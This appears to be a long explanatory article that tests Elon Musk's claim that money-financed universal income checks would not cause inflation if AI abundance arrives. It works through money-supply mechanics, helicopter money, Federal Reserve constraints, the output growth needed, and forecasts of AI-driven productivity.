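No economist seems to have defended the claim without reservations. Ibrahima Dramé of the Henry George School of Social Science came fairly close in *What Would Henry George Say?* (2026). He thought Musk's point had "some merit" in theory, because producers can respond to extra spending by making more. He made an exception for land but said it did not invalidate the argument. Mariano Torres, a professor at Adelphi University, gave more weight to such exceptions. Davis (2026), in *Elon Musk Lays Out 'the Best Way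 To Deal With Unemployment'*, quoted him as saying that new income would raise prices in housing and health care, where supply is constrained.

Widerquist wants a high universal income as much as Musk does, but he called the inflation prediction “naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking”. He accepted that it could come true but said a government can't count on that every year. He expects taxes to be necessary at some point to restrain other spending. The checks are supposed to be permanent, and a few years of very fast growth would not make them safe in a year of slow growth.

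MacCulloch had criticized Musk's rule a year earlier for a different reason, pointing out that it would lead to falling prices, not stable ones. He meant this as a correction, but within days of the April post Musk had adopted the conclusion himself, saying that “you must issue dollars to people or there will be massive disinflation”.

Another monetary economist, David Beckworth, has considered a similar future without endorsing Musk's plan. Jang reports in *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing* that Beckworth imagined artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) raising real growth to 6 percent a year. He would have the Fed keep total dollar income growing at about 4 percent and let prices fall by about 2 percent, because forcing prices up would risk asset bubbles. Unlike Musk, he wouldn't create extra money to prevent deflation.

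Sridhar Vembu, who co-founded the Indian software company Zoho, also preferred to let prices fall. In Business Today's *AI impact* (2026), he argued that competition would pass the abundance on to consumers if governments enforced their existing anti-monopoly laws. He accused Musk of assuming that prices would not fall, which is at best one interpretation of Musk's first post. Cheaper goods also don't help someone with no income or savings, although Vembu expects nursing, teaching and other human work to survive.

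His point about monopoly is more useful. Output in the equation of exchange means what companies actually produce, which may be much less than their machines could produce. A company that owned most of the robots might make more money by holding back production and keeping prices high. Musk's claim depends on the owners using their machines, which strong competition would make more likely.

In The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics*, the economist Peter Earle used the stock market as evidence against coming abundance. He argued that investors are paying for future profits, which would be hard to sustain if everything became abundant and prices collapsed. But investors could expect prices to fall and profits to rise together. If output rose elevenfold and prices fell by 55 percent, companies' total sales would still be about five times as large in dollars. Earle also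 objected that land and other scarce things won't become plentiful, which doesn't depend on what investors think.

Musk found warmer support outside economics. Crypto advocates took up his argument over the summer, according to Colliander. The writer Tomas Pueyo sketched a similar income in *AI* but, unlike Musk, conceded that printing money for it would cause inflation. He defended the payments anyway because he expected prices to rise mainly for things that were still truly scarce.

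Few of these people were answering the same part of the argument, and velocity got the least attention.

| What Musk needs | Who disputes it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast output growth | Hanke, Sanyal, Bourne | AI is costly, and the boom is speculative |
| Money creation slower than output growth | Sanyal, Widerquist | The payments cost too much, or need taxes behind them |
| Velocity that doesn't rise much | Mises Institute | Musk ignores the demand for money |
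| Enough of the things people want to buy | Rai, Earle, Torres, Dramé (land only) | Some supplies can't expand with spending |
| Goods that arrive in time | Reason (by implication) | People may stop working while the economy still needs them |

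## Would the checks add to the money supply?

The checks would add to the money supply only if banks or the Federal Reserve ended up holding the bonds that fund them. If the government taxed people for the money or borrowed it from their savings, M2 would end up unchanged, however large the checks were.

### Following $1 trillion

Suppose Congress votes to send out $1 trillion, a little under $3,000 for every American. The Treasury keeps its cash in an account at the Fed, where commercial banks also keep their reserves. M2 counts neither, because it covers only money the public holds. M2 therefore rises when the Treasury pays people and falls when they pay the Treasury.

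If taxes cover the checks, the Treasury takes $1 trillion out of people's bank deposits and then sends the same amount back into them. M2 dips for a few weeks and recovers, though different people now hold the money.

Borrowing from the public has the same effect on M2. A pension fund pays for its new bonds out of a bank account, the Treasury sends that money to households, and total deposits return to their old level. But the public now owns an extra $1 trillion of bonds, which it would not have after a tax.

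If banks buy the bonds, nobody's deposits fall. The banks pay with reserves, the Treasury sends the checks, and the banks get the reserves back when people deposit the checks. The banks end up with $1 trillion more in bonds and owe their depositors $1 trillion more, so M2 grows by $1 trillion.

The Fed pays for bonds by creating new reserves. Investors buy the new bonds from the Treasury and then sell them to the Fed, which restores their deposits. Households still get their checks, so M2 rises by $1 trillion, and this time banks' reserves rise by $1 trillion too.

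| Who provides the $1 trillion | M2 | Bank reserves | What the public ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | No change | No change | The same money in different hands |
| The public, by buying bonds | No change | No change | $1 trillion more in bonds |
| Banks, by buying bonds | Up $1 trillion | No change | $1 trillion more in deposits |
| The Fed, by buying bonds | Up $1 trillion | Up $1 trillion | $1 trillion more in deposits |

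After these first effects, M2 also depends on how households use the checks. Spending a deposit moves it to someone else's account, but using it to pay off a credit card cancels the debt and removes the deposit from M2.

The Fed's new reserves may not last either. Money and Banking's *A Primer on Helicopter Money* follows a $100 payment through the accounts of a central bank that steers interest rates and pays nothing on reserves, as the Fed did before 2008. Banks don't want the extra reserves, so they swap them for some of the central bank's bonds, and the new central bank money disappears. Banks now fund the payment instead of the central bank, but the household still has its $100 deposit, so M2 is still $100 higher.

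### Does a deficit create money?

A deficit adds to the money supply, as measured by M2, only to the extent that banks or the Fed buy the bonds that finance it. Musk has talked as if every deficit adds to the money supply, most clearly in a remark to Nikhil Kamath about deficits of $2 trillion, which Fox Business reported.

M2 grew by about $1.3 trillion in the year to October 2026, well below $2 trillion, and some of that growth did not come from the government. When a bank makes a $300,000 mortgage, for example, it creates a $300,000 deposit for the seller. Deficits and the money supply can also move in opposite directions. M2 fell in 2023, when the federal deficit was about $1.7 trillion, and it grew every year from 1998 to 2001, when the government ran surpluses.

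Musk may have had the pandemic in mind, when government checks and the money supply rose together. Castro, Cavallo and Zarutskie (2022), in *Understanding Bank Deposit Growth during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, report that bank deposits rose more than 35 percent in two years. The FDIC, the agency that insures deposits, attributed part of the rise to government support.

By treating deficits as money growth, Musk makes his own test harder to pass. A $2 trillion deficit is about 9 percent of M2, so on his assumption output would have to grow by more than 9 percent a year. Money actually grew by 5.7 percent, so output would only have to grow faster than that. The checks needn't increase money growth if taxpayers fund them.

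### Who can create dollars?

In June Musk called for payments straight from the Treasury, but the Treasury can send only what is in its account. It oversees the printing of notes and the minting of coins, but the Fed creates money in practice, by buying assets, as McKenna (2025), in *Elon Musk says he and DOGE found 14 ‘magic money computers’*, explained. Commercial banks create most of the rest by lending. (A much-discussed loophole would let the Treasury mint a platinum coin with a face value of, say, $1 trillion and deposit it at the Fed. The Obama and Biden administrations both rejected the idea.)

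The Fed can't fill the Treasury's account by buying bonds from it, either. The Federal Reserve's *Section 14. Open-Market Operations* reproduces the law, which lets the Fed buy government bonds “but only in the open market”, meaning from investors. One exception, in the U.S. Code's *31 USC 5301*, provides for agreements under which the Fed buys and holds an extra $3 billion directly, enough for checks of about $9 each.

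Garbade (2014) traced the history of the rule in *Direct Purchases of U.S. Treasury Securities by Federal Reserve Banks*. The Fed first lent directly to the Treasury in March 1917, days before the US entered the First World War, when it reluctantly provided $50 million at 2 percent, less than the market rate. Congress banned such lending in 1935, allowed a limited exemption in 1942 to help finance the next war, and let the exemption lapse in 1981. Marriner Eccles, who chaired the Fed in the 1930s and 1940s, said the ban was supposed to discourage deficits by making the government borrow from the market. Garbade called that reasoning fallacious because the Fed could still buy the same bonds from investors.

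Bernanke (2002) made the same point about tax cuts in *Deflation*, a speech he gave as a Fed governor. A tax cut paid for with new money is equivalent to one paid for with bonds that the Fed then buys, so the Treasury and the Fed need no formal agreement. The same is true of checks. The open-market rule adds a step, but the more important restriction is that the Fed decides whether to buy, and neither the president nor the Treasury can order it to.

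Musk overlooks this choice. He told Kamath that deflation was likely because money creation couldn't keep up with output. But the Fed can create reserves by changing numbers in an account, while raising output with robots takes factories, metal and electricity. Bernanke said that the government could produce as many dollars as it wished “at essentially no cost”, and that a determined government could therefore always cause inflation. Money will grow more slowly than output only if the Fed wants it to, or if banks and borrowers don't want to create more.

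### How the Fed could offset the checks

The Fed aims for inflation of 2 percent a year and adjusts interest rates to try to hit that target. If the checks led people to spend an extra $700 billion when the economy was already producing all it could, the Fed would raise rates until other spending fell by about the same amount. Mortgages and car loans would cost more, some companies would put off building, and savers would have more reason to keep saving. Banks would also make fewer loans, and so create fewer deposits. If lending slowed enough, M2 might grow no faster with the checks than without them.

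Musk's prediction that "there will not be inflation" could come true without an AI boom if the Fed were willing to raise rates far enough. The same reasoning undermines his prediction of deflation. If robots were pushing prices down, a Fed that still wanted 2 percent inflation would cut rates, buy bonds and let the money supply grow until inflation reached that target. Technology affects how much the Fed has to do to reach its target, but the inflation rate is partly a policy choice.

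Offsetting large checks with high interest rates would badly hurt the investment Musk is counting on, because data centers, power plants and robot factories take years to pay for themselves. The government would also pay more interest on its debt. The national debt passed $38 trillion in late 2025, with about $30 trillion of it owed to lenders other than the government's own funds. Each extra percentage point of interest on that $30 trillion would eventually cost about $300 billion a year.

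A government in that position may lean on its central bank to keep rates low. Economists call it fiscal dominance when the central bank sets policy to suit the government's finances instead of to control prices. This happened in the US, where the Fed held the interest rate on long-term Treasury bonds at or below 2.5 percent for nearly a decade, until a 1951 agreement with the Treasury freed it from doing so. Bernanke notes that the policy collapsed because the money the Fed created to buy Treasury securities was pushing prices up. Musk's claim is weakest under fiscal dominance, because the government could be creating money to cover its bills and the central bank would not be free to stop it.

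### Helicopter money

For decades, economists have studied checks paid for with new money, usually under the name "helicopter money". The name comes from Milton Friedman, who in 1969 imagined a helicopter dropping $1,000 in bills on a community that was sure the drop would never be repeated. If a helicopter dropped another $100 on the island with $100 in circulation and 50 loaves at $4 each, people would have twice as much money as they wanted to hold. They would try to spend the extra, and the price would rise to $8 if the bakers could bake no more, but stay at $4 if they had meanwhile learned to bake 100 loaves.

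That second case is a small-scale version of Musk's claim. But Musk's checks would keep coming, unlike Friedman's one-time helicopter drop, so output would have to keep growing to match.

Friedman also proposed a real policy of this kind in 1948. As summarized in *The effects of a money-financed fiscal stimulus* (Galí, 2020), the government would issue money to pay for its deficits in recessions and use its surpluses in booms to withdraw money. Musk wants the checks to arrive during the greatest boom in history, when Friedman's plan would have required the government to take money out of circulation, unless mass unemployment had wiped out the surplus.

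Bernanke revived the idea of helicopter money in 2002 as a cure for deflation. In *The Simple Analytics of Helicopter Money*, Buiter (2014) proved formally that a permanent transfer of new, interest-free money always raises demand if three conditions hold. People must get some benefit from money besides interest, such as being able to pay with it. The state must never have to redeem it for anything else. And money must be worth something. The government can then raise private demand, in principle without limit, so Buiter calls deflation caused by weak spending a "policy choice".

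Buiter's proof partly supports Musk, since it implies that checks could prevent the deflation he fears. But a government that can raise demand without limit can also raise it faster than robots raise output. The proof also wouldn't apply in the future Musk describes for 2036, when money won't matter, because its first and third conditions would no longer hold.

Friedman's story and Buiter's proof don't give the size of the effect on prices, but Galí estimated it in a standard model in which companies change their prices only occasionally. The government gives households a payment worth 1 percent of output in the first quarter, and the payment halves each quarter after that. If the government pays for it with new money, output rises by about half a percent at first, and yearly inflation is about 0.4 percentage points higher at its peak a year later. If the government issues bonds instead,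 output and inflation don't change, because the model's households expect higher taxes later and save the whole payment to meet them.

That last result can't be right for Musk's checks, since someone who has lost a job will spend most of a check on rent and food. In 2016, after leaving the Fed, Bernanke wrote in Brookings' *What tools does the Fed have left?* that people seem to save much less against future taxes than such models assume.

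The money-financed result is a better guide, though a rough one. Galí's payments total about half a percent of a year's output, or about $150 billion in today's US economy. If the effect scales in proportion, a one-time $1 trillion in payments would raise inflation by about two and a half percentage points at its peak. Galí says he meant the model to show how the policy works, not to give realistic numbers. The model also has no trend growth, so it estimates the effect of the checks without the abundance that is supposed to offset it.

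Bernanke also proposed a way to decide how much money to create. Congress would set up a special Treasury account at the Fed, and only the Fed could put new money into it, up to a limit. The account would be empty almost all the time. When the Fed judged that the economy needed more spending, it would fill the account, and Congress would decide whether and how to use the money.

Musk's proposal has no comparable control on money creation. But Bernanke designed his control for rare emergencies, and he warned that money-financed payments could be counterproductive if the economy's problem was not a shortage of spending. The account would usually be empty, so people could not live on payments from it. Taxes could instead fund a steady check, with new money added only in years when the Fed thought prices would otherwise fall too far.

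### Why new money isn't free

Friedman's bills paid no interest, but reserves at the Fed now do, which makes a big difference to what the checks would cost. Suppose the Fed creates $1 trillion to buy the bonds that fund the checks, and all interest rates are 4 percent. The Treasury pays the Fed $40 billion a year on the bonds. The Fed passes its profits back to the Treasury, so that $40 billion would return if reserves paid no interest. But the Fed has to pay the banks $40 billion a year on the new reserves. That leaves no profit to pass back, so the government pays as much as if it had borrowed the money.

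The Fed could stop paying the interest, but it would then lose control of interest rates, because banks would all try to lend their unwanted reserves overnight and the overnight rate would fall toward zero. Borio and Disyatat (2016), in *Helicopter money*, concluded that a central bank has three options. It can leave rates at zero forever and give up on controlling inflation. It can pay interest on the reserves, which makes the new money equivalent to debt. Or it can force banks to hold reserves that pay nothing, which amounts to a tax on banks that their customers may end up paying. Bernanke suggested charging banks a permanent fee to recover the interest, which by Borio and Disyatat's reasoning is also a tax.

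Narayana Kocherlakota, a former president of the Minneapolis Fed, raised the same objection. According to VoxEU's *The true costs of helicopter money*, he argued that money that pays interest provides little more stimulus than government debt. *The Power of Helicopter Money Revisited*, published by the Bank of Canada, tested the idea in two models. When reserves paid interest, money-financed payments raised spending no more than bond-financed ones. When money paid no interest, money-financed payments could raise spending more, but only because the central bank stopped setting interest rates in its usual way. The same result could be achieved if the government borrowed and the central bank promised to keep rates low.

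Banknotes still pay no interest, so the Fed can issue as many as people want to hold without this cost. About $2.4 trillion of US currency is in circulation. If output grew by 10 percent a year with steady prices, and people wanted more cash in proportion, the Fed could issue about $240 billion a year, enough to cover roughly a quarter of the $1 trillion. If the government printed more, people would deposit the extra notes at their banks, and the notes would become interest-bearing reserves.

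M2 growth is therefore a poor guide to whether the checks would raise prices. Because the Fed pays interest on reserves, who buys the bonds matters less than how much the government pays out without taxing it back and what the Fed does about interest rates. Musk was wrong to treat deficits as money growth, but deficits may be a better guide than M2 to the checks' effect on prices.

### Taxes as a brake

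Widerquist doubts that abundance can be relied on every year, so he would use a “well-targeted tax policy” to hold down spending by wealthier people and leave room for those who gain from the checks to spend more. His taxes would restrain total spending as well as raise money, so they should be judged by how much spending they prevent.

By that test, matching every dollar of checks with a dollar of tax may not be enough. Suppose the people who receive $1 trillion spend 90 cents of each dollar, while the people who pay the tax cut their spending by only 50 cents per dollar and cover the rest by saving less. M2 doesn't change, but total spending rises by $400 billion, so velocity goes up. The government would have to collect $1.8 trillion in tax to keep total spending unchanged. A tax on luxury spending would affect what a billionaire buys more directly than a tax on the billionaire's shares,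 which might barely affect it.

AI abundance would reduce the amount of tax needed. In this example, if the economy could produce an extra $400 billion of the things people wanted, a $1 trillion tax would be enough. But Congress changes taxes slowly, and nobody knows in advance how much output will grow. The government would have to set taxes for a fairly ordinary year and leave the Fed to handle the surprises. That way, the policy wouldn't depend on a correct forecast every year.

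Modern monetary theory, which Steve Hanke attacked in 2019, starts from a similar view of taxes. Its supporters argue that a government that issues its own currency doesn't need to collect money before spending it. They say inflation, not revenue, limits its spending, because prices rise once the economy runs out of workers and materials. In their view, taxes help mainly by reducing how much the public can spend.

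One of its leading economists has answered Musk directly. In March 2025, while he was running DOGE, Musk complained that the government had 14 “magic money computers” that “just send money out of nothing”. Tcherneva, in *Tcherneva on Musk’s “Magic Money Computers”*, replied that the system is designed to work this way. She argued that the US government finances itself, that it doesn't depend on borrowing or on wealthy taxpayers, and that it is virtually impossible for it to run out of cash. She pointed to the pandemic, when Washington increased spending on a wartime scale within a year. (What prices did afterwards is a separate matter.)

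Tcherneva treats the Treasury and the Fed as one institution. That is reasonable over the long run, because the Fed would probably not let the government default. But day to day, the Treasury has to tax or borrow before it can pay, and since 1981 it has had no general right to borrow from the Fed when its account runs low. McKenna also quoted David Andolfatto, a former senior vice president at the St. Louis Fed, who thought Musk was really complaining about poor auditing and called the government's power to create money "neither here nor there".

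By June 2026 Musk wanted the Treasury to send everyone money, which brought him close to Tcherneva's position. Both think the supply of goods limits government spending more than revenue does. But under modern monetary theory, the government would stop spending or raise taxes when it reached that limit, while Musk expects robots to keep raising the limit so that spending never reaches it. Tcherneva also favors a different program, and is best known for proposing that the government guarantee everyone a job. Supporters argue that a job guarantee restrains inflation better than universal checks because spending on it falls automatically when private employers start hiring.

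### Public stakes in AI companies

According to a report in the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti*, *Маск предложил раздать американцам деньги из бюджета* (2026), Musk's June post compared direct payments with the government taking stakes in the largest AI companies, and he preferred the payments. He was replying to the proposal for government stakes, which needs no new money.

*Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) described the two main plans for giving the public a stake in AI companies, after Trump told reporters earlier that month that the public could become "a partner" in AI. Under a plan that OpenAI supports, AI companies would voluntarily donate shares, perhaps 1 to 5 percent, to a public fund that could pay citizens. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a compulsory transfer of 50 percent, which would include seats on the companies' boards and use some of the revenue for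 cash payments. The closest American model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays state residents a yearly share of oil revenue.

If an AI company pays a dividend to the fund and the fund passes it on, deposits move from the company to households and M2 stays the same. M2 also stays the same if the fund sells some of its shares to investors and pays out the proceeds. It would grow only if someone borrowed from a bank to make one of these payments. Prices could still rise a little, as with tax-funded checks, because households would probably spend more of the money than the company or its other shareholders would have.

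The payments would be small at first. OpenAI was worth more than $850 billion in June, so a 5 percent stake was worth about $42 billion, enough for a single payment of $125 to each American. Half the company would be worth $425 billion, and a fund that paid out 4 percent of that each year could send everyone $50. Nolan also points out that these companies were still losing money, that nobody had settled who would run the fund, and that Trump's version would probably need approval from Congress.

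Small early payments reduce the risk of inflation. The checks would become large only if AI profits did, and large profits would usually mean that AI was producing a lot. A fixed payment from the Treasury, by contrast, would cost the same even if AI abundance arrived ten years late.

But profits are an imperfect measure of abundance. If AI companies competed hard, they might produce a great deal and earn little, so people would get cheap goods and small checks. A monopoly that held back production might make large profits, and the checks would be large even though goods were still scarce. The fund would also have a reason to favor monopolies, since its payments would depend on their profits.

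Musk had a personal interest in the choice because SpaceX now owns his AI company, xAI, and a compulsory stake could have included it. A public fund would not have depended on his argument that output will outgrow the money supply, and his own proposal depends on it only if banks or the Fed fund the checks.

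## How fast would output have to grow to cover the checks?

US output would have to grow by about 14 percent in the first year to cover checks of $1,000 a month for every adult, and by about 86 percent to cover checks of $75,000 a year. Both figures assume that new money pays for all of the checks and that the velocity of money stays constant. Output actually grew by about 2.3 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Musk has never named an amount, so the figures in this section are illustrations, not estimates of his plan.

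### The first year

The Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures* put M2 at $23.5 trillion in October 2026. Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a page on a data site, puts nominal GDP at $33.0 trillion a year in the third quarter. The Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* count just under 270 million adults in July 2025. Sending each of them $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year. (Ryan Bourne's $3.7 trillion for the same monthly payment implies about 308 million recipients, so he must have included many children.)

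If the full $3.2 trillion were new money, M2 would grow by 3.2 ÷ 23.5, or about 14 percent. At constant velocity, total spending would grow by the same percentage, so output would also have to grow by about 14 percent to keep prices flat. That is more than the checks' share of GDP, which is about 10 percent, because people spend each dollar of M2 about 1.4 times a year. The $3.2 trillion of new money would therefore lead to about $4.5 trillion of extra spending.

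| Yearly check per adult | Total cost | Share of GDP | Output growth needed in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $3.2 trillion | 10% | 14% |
| $40,000 | $10.8 trillion | 33% | 46% |
| $75,000 | $20.2 trillion | 61% | 86% |
| $150,000 | $40.5 trillion | 123% | 172% |

M2 is about $87,000 per adult, so each percentage point of output growth allows about $870 of new money per adult per year, or $73 a month, without adding to inflation. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) puts average US growth since 1947 at 3.1 percent a year, which would allow about $225 a month.

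The fastest year on record was 1942, when output grew by about 19 percent as factories turned to war production. Growth at that rate would cover the $12,000 check but less than half of the $40,000 one. Much of the extra output in 1942 was tanks and aircraft, which households couldn't have bought.

If the checks led people to spend their money 10 percent faster, that would raise the growth needed for the smallest check from 14 percent to 25 percent. Funding part of the checks with taxes would lower the required growth, because that part adds nothing to M2.

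### Paying every year

The checks are supposed to be permanent, so one very good year isn't enough. If prices and velocity both stay flat, money can grow only as fast as output. M2 is about 0.7 times GDP, which gives a limit on how much new money the government and the banks can create between them:

new money as a share of GDP = (M2 ÷ GDP) × growth rate of output

With growth of 3 percent, the limit on new money is about 2 percent of GDP. With growth of 30 percent, it is about 21 percent. The formula measures new money against GDP at the start of the year, which makes little difference when growth is modest. At 30 percent growth, the same money is only about 16 percent of GDP at the end of the year. At constant velocity, the whole money supply is worth no more than about 70 percent of the current year's GDP, so new money could not exceed that share without raising prices, however fast output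 grew.

Bank lending already uses the room that output growth creates for new money. M2 grew by $1.3 trillion, or 5.9 percent, in the year to October, without any checks. With output growing 2.3 percent, M2 could have grown by only about $540 billion at flat prices, or about $1 trillion at the Fed's 2 percent inflation target. So there is currently no room for money-financed checks of any size unless the Fed makes banks lend less.

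If the check stays the same size, the output growth needed to cover it gradually falls, because each year's payments add the same number of dollars to a growing stock of money. If the check instead rises with output, it adds the same percentage every year, so the required growth never falls.

| Yearly check | Growth needed in year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
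| $12,000, fixed | 14% | 9% | 6% | 2.4 times as much |
| $12,000 at first, rising with output | 14% | 14% | 14% | 3.6 times as much |
| $75,000, fixed | 86% | 19% | 10% | 9.6 times as much |
| $75,000 at first, rising with output | 86% | 86% | 86% | About 500 times as much |

(The rising checks are a constant share of the previous year's GDP, and the table leaves no room for bank lending.)

Fixed checks look much more affordable, but they would not stay "high" for long. After ten years, the $12,000 checks would have fallen from 10 percent of GDP to about 4 percent. Each check would buy as much as it did at the start, since prices haven't changed, but everybody with a share in the growing economy would have become far richer than people living on the check.

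In July Musk gave the example of output rising elevenfold. If that took ten years, it would be slightly more than enough for a decade of fixed $75,000 checks. But the checks would start at full size, while output would grow gradually. Suppose output grew at a steady 25 percent a year, reaching 9.6 times its starting level. At constant velocity, prices would jump by 48 percent in the first year, stand about 80 percent higher after three years, and return to their starting level only in the tenth, so Musk's claim would hold for the decade as a whole but not for its first three years.

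Musk has promised that output will grow more than elevenfold. eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* (2026) quotes his April reply to people who asked how everyone could afford luxuries, in which he said output would be “several orders of magnitude higher than today’s economy”. He gave no date. If he meant a thousand times higher, getting there in ten years would require output to roughly double every year, which would cover any check in the second table. Getting there in fifty years would require growth of about 15 percent a year, which would barely cover a rising check that began at $1,000 a month and would leave banks almost no room to lend.

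### Output and productivity now

US output is growing far more slowly than this. A September revision in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026) raised growth in the first quarter of 2026 from 2.1 to 2.5 percent. That brings growth over the year to the third quarter to about 2.3 percent, which is below the average since 1947. Even if output grew for a year at the third quarter's rate of 4.3 percent, that would cover checks of only about $310 a month per adult, before counting any bank lending. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cited an estimate that growth would slow to 2.9 percent in the fourth quarter.

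Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better measure of AI's effect than output. Output can also grow because people work more hours, but nobody expects people to work more under a policy that lets them live well without a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, shows productivity rising at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Output rose by 4.9 percent while hours didn't rise, which is roughly what one would expect if AI were starting to replace labor. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggested that the surge could explain why employers added only about 63,000 jobs a month that quarter despite strong growth.

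One quarter is weak evidence, though. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that productivity had risen at a 5.2 percent rate in the third quarter of 2025. It must have revised that figure down since, because the latest 4.9 percent is the fastest since 2020. Over the past year productivity rose by 2.4 percent. It has risen by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2 percent average since 1947. If AI has raised productivity growth, it has so far only brought it back to about its long-run average.

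Manufacturing looks worse, with output per hour down 0.1 percent over the past year and up only 0.3 percent a year since 2019. Musk expects most of the abundance to come from robots, and factories are an obvious place for them to appear first. These figures show that the growth he is counting on has not begun, but they don't show that the robots will fail, because companies have put very few humanoid robots to work so far.

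### From modest gains to explosive growth

Economists who try to forecast the effect of AI disagree enormously, mainly about how much work AI will take over and how soon.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT gave an estimate near the bottom of the range. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would take over or assist within ten years (4.6 percent) by the average cost saving on those tasks (about 14 percent). The result is a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the whole decade. Extra investment would bring the gain in GDP to around 1 percent.

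Acemoglu's method is sensible, but his inputs are out of date. They come from research on AI systems from 2023 and earlier, and current models can do far more. If AI instead halved the cost of half of all tasks within ten years, total costs would fall by a quarter, and the same resources would produce a third more. That would add about 2.9 percentage points a year to the current growth rate of 2.3 percent. Growth of about 5.2 percent would be a historic boom, but output would still grow more slowly than M2 does now.

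Goldman Sachs was more optimistic in 2023, estimating that generative AI could raise world output by 7 percent over ten years. It reasoned that AI could do up to a quarter of current work and that most of the people displaced would find other productive work. David Beckworth went further with a thought experiment in which artificial general intelligence raises growth to 6 percent a year.

Several of these forecasts describe a one-time rise in output, which makes room for only a one-time amount of new money. A 1 percent rise makes room for about $870 per adult, less than one monthly check of $1,000. Goldman's 7 percent would cover six monthly checks. Musk guessed in October that AI without robots would add 20 to 30 percent to world output. If that applied to the US, it would cover 17 to 26 monthly checks, after which the government would need another source of money or another rise in output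 of the same size. A permanent payment needs output to keep growing quickly, which most forecasts of AI's effects don't predict.

Forecasts of explosive growth do. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, and judged it plausible this century. The reasoning starts from a limit on ordinary growth. A company can buy a second machine for each worker, but the second adds less than the first because the worker can't run both at full speed. If machines ran themselves, that limit would disappear. More output would pay for more machines, which would produce more output, and growth would depend on how quickly the machines could pay for their own replacements:

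growth = (share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines) − share of machines that wear out

The US capital stock, including houses and roads, is worth about three times a year's output, so a dollar of it produces about 33 cents a year. Suppose the economy invested a third of its output and a tenth of its machines wore out each year. For output to grow by 30 percent a year, each dollar of machines would have to produce $1.20 a year, between three and four times what capital produces now. That is demanding but not absurd for machines that could work day and night and design better versions of themselves. If AI also sped up research, output per dollar of machines would keep rising and growth would accelerate.

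Growth of 30 percent would make room for about $26,000 per adult in the first year, not enough for a $40,000 check. But that amount would grow by 30 percent a year, reaching about $75,000 by the fifth year. Under explosive growth, Musk's arithmetic therefore works within a few years if the government starts with small checks and raises them as output grows.

### Bottleneck tasks

Explosive growth requires machines to do nearly everything, because work that still needs people holds back the rest. To release software, for example, somebody has to decide what to build, write the code, review and test it, and get the result to users. If AI speeds up only the coding, finished code piles up waiting for review.

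*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the coding activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, as they adopted three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, raised activity by 40 percent. The total gain reached 140 percent with coding agents that work alongside the programmer, and 180 percent with agents that work by themselves.

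The gains shrank at each later stage. Demirer and colleagues found that the 180 percent increase in coding activity came with only 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. They also found that the number of new apps rose moderately in four large app marketplaces, but total app use did not increase.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, adding AI without more human effort would be as useless as adding a taxi without a driver. At a very high value, either could do the whole job. A rough calculation shows how restrictive 0.25 is. It uses the standard formula for an elasticity of that size, with weights chosen so that 180 percent more coding produces 30 percent more releases. If human effort stayed the same, even unlimited coding would increase releases by only about 33 percent.

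In the wider economy, people could move into the work that machines can't yet do, so the human effort spent on it would grow. Suppose machines did 90 percent of the economy's work at no cost and everyone moved to the remaining 10 percent. Output could then rise tenfold, but no further until machines took over more of the work. A tenfold rise would be just enough to cover ten years of checks fixed at $75,000, but it assumes that people who receive $75,000 a year keep working. If half of them stopped, output could rise only fivefold, and the checks would cause inflation.

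The answer depends mainly on how long the bottlenecks last. The study by Demirer and colleagues appeared in May 2026, and newer agents do more of the reviewing and testing that held releases back. The 30 percent figure describes a period when AI had taken over one part of the job much faster than the others, so it does not establish a permanent ceiling. Nor does the 180 percent figure measure growth in output. Bottlenecks are also easier to remove in software than in physical work. An agent that learns to review code can do so everywhere within days, whereas a robot that learns to install wiring still has to be built, delivered and powered.

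Some evidence suggests that human labor is not a bottleneck across the whole economy. If labor were the scarce input, employers would have to compete for workers, and labor's share of income should rise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that labor's share of output in nonfarm businesses fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since its records began in 1947. But the share started falling around 2000, long before AI could have affected it much.

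Later data on software support a similar conclusion. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found that the rate at which programmers publish new software packages has grown faster since coding agents arrived in early 2025. The paper also counted nearly 2 million public GitHub files with instructions for such agents. But it cautions that the totals include abandoned projects, so they don't show how much usable software people gained, and that the data don't establish that agents caused the increase.

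Even useful software may not do much to hold prices down, because the Y in the equation of exchange covers only things people buy. If an accountant has an AI agent write a scheduling program to replace a commercial one that costs $200 a year, she is no worse off, but she has that $200 to spend on something else. Free goods make people better off without absorbing any of the money the checks put into circulation. Musk's inflation claim depends on a great deal more output that people pay for.

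### The three-year forecast

At the end of November 2025, Musk forecast that output growth would overtake money growth “in three years or less”, according to Fox Business. That means by late 2028.

The gap is still wide after one year, with money growing by 5.9 percent and output by 2.3 percent. It has also been widening. From the third quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, output grew at an annual rate of 1.3 percent and M2 at 4.1 percent. Over the next two quarters, output growth rose to 3.2 percent, but M2 growth rose to 7.0 percent. Output has to catch up with money growth, which itself tends to rise when output grows faster, because companies and households borrow more in a boom.

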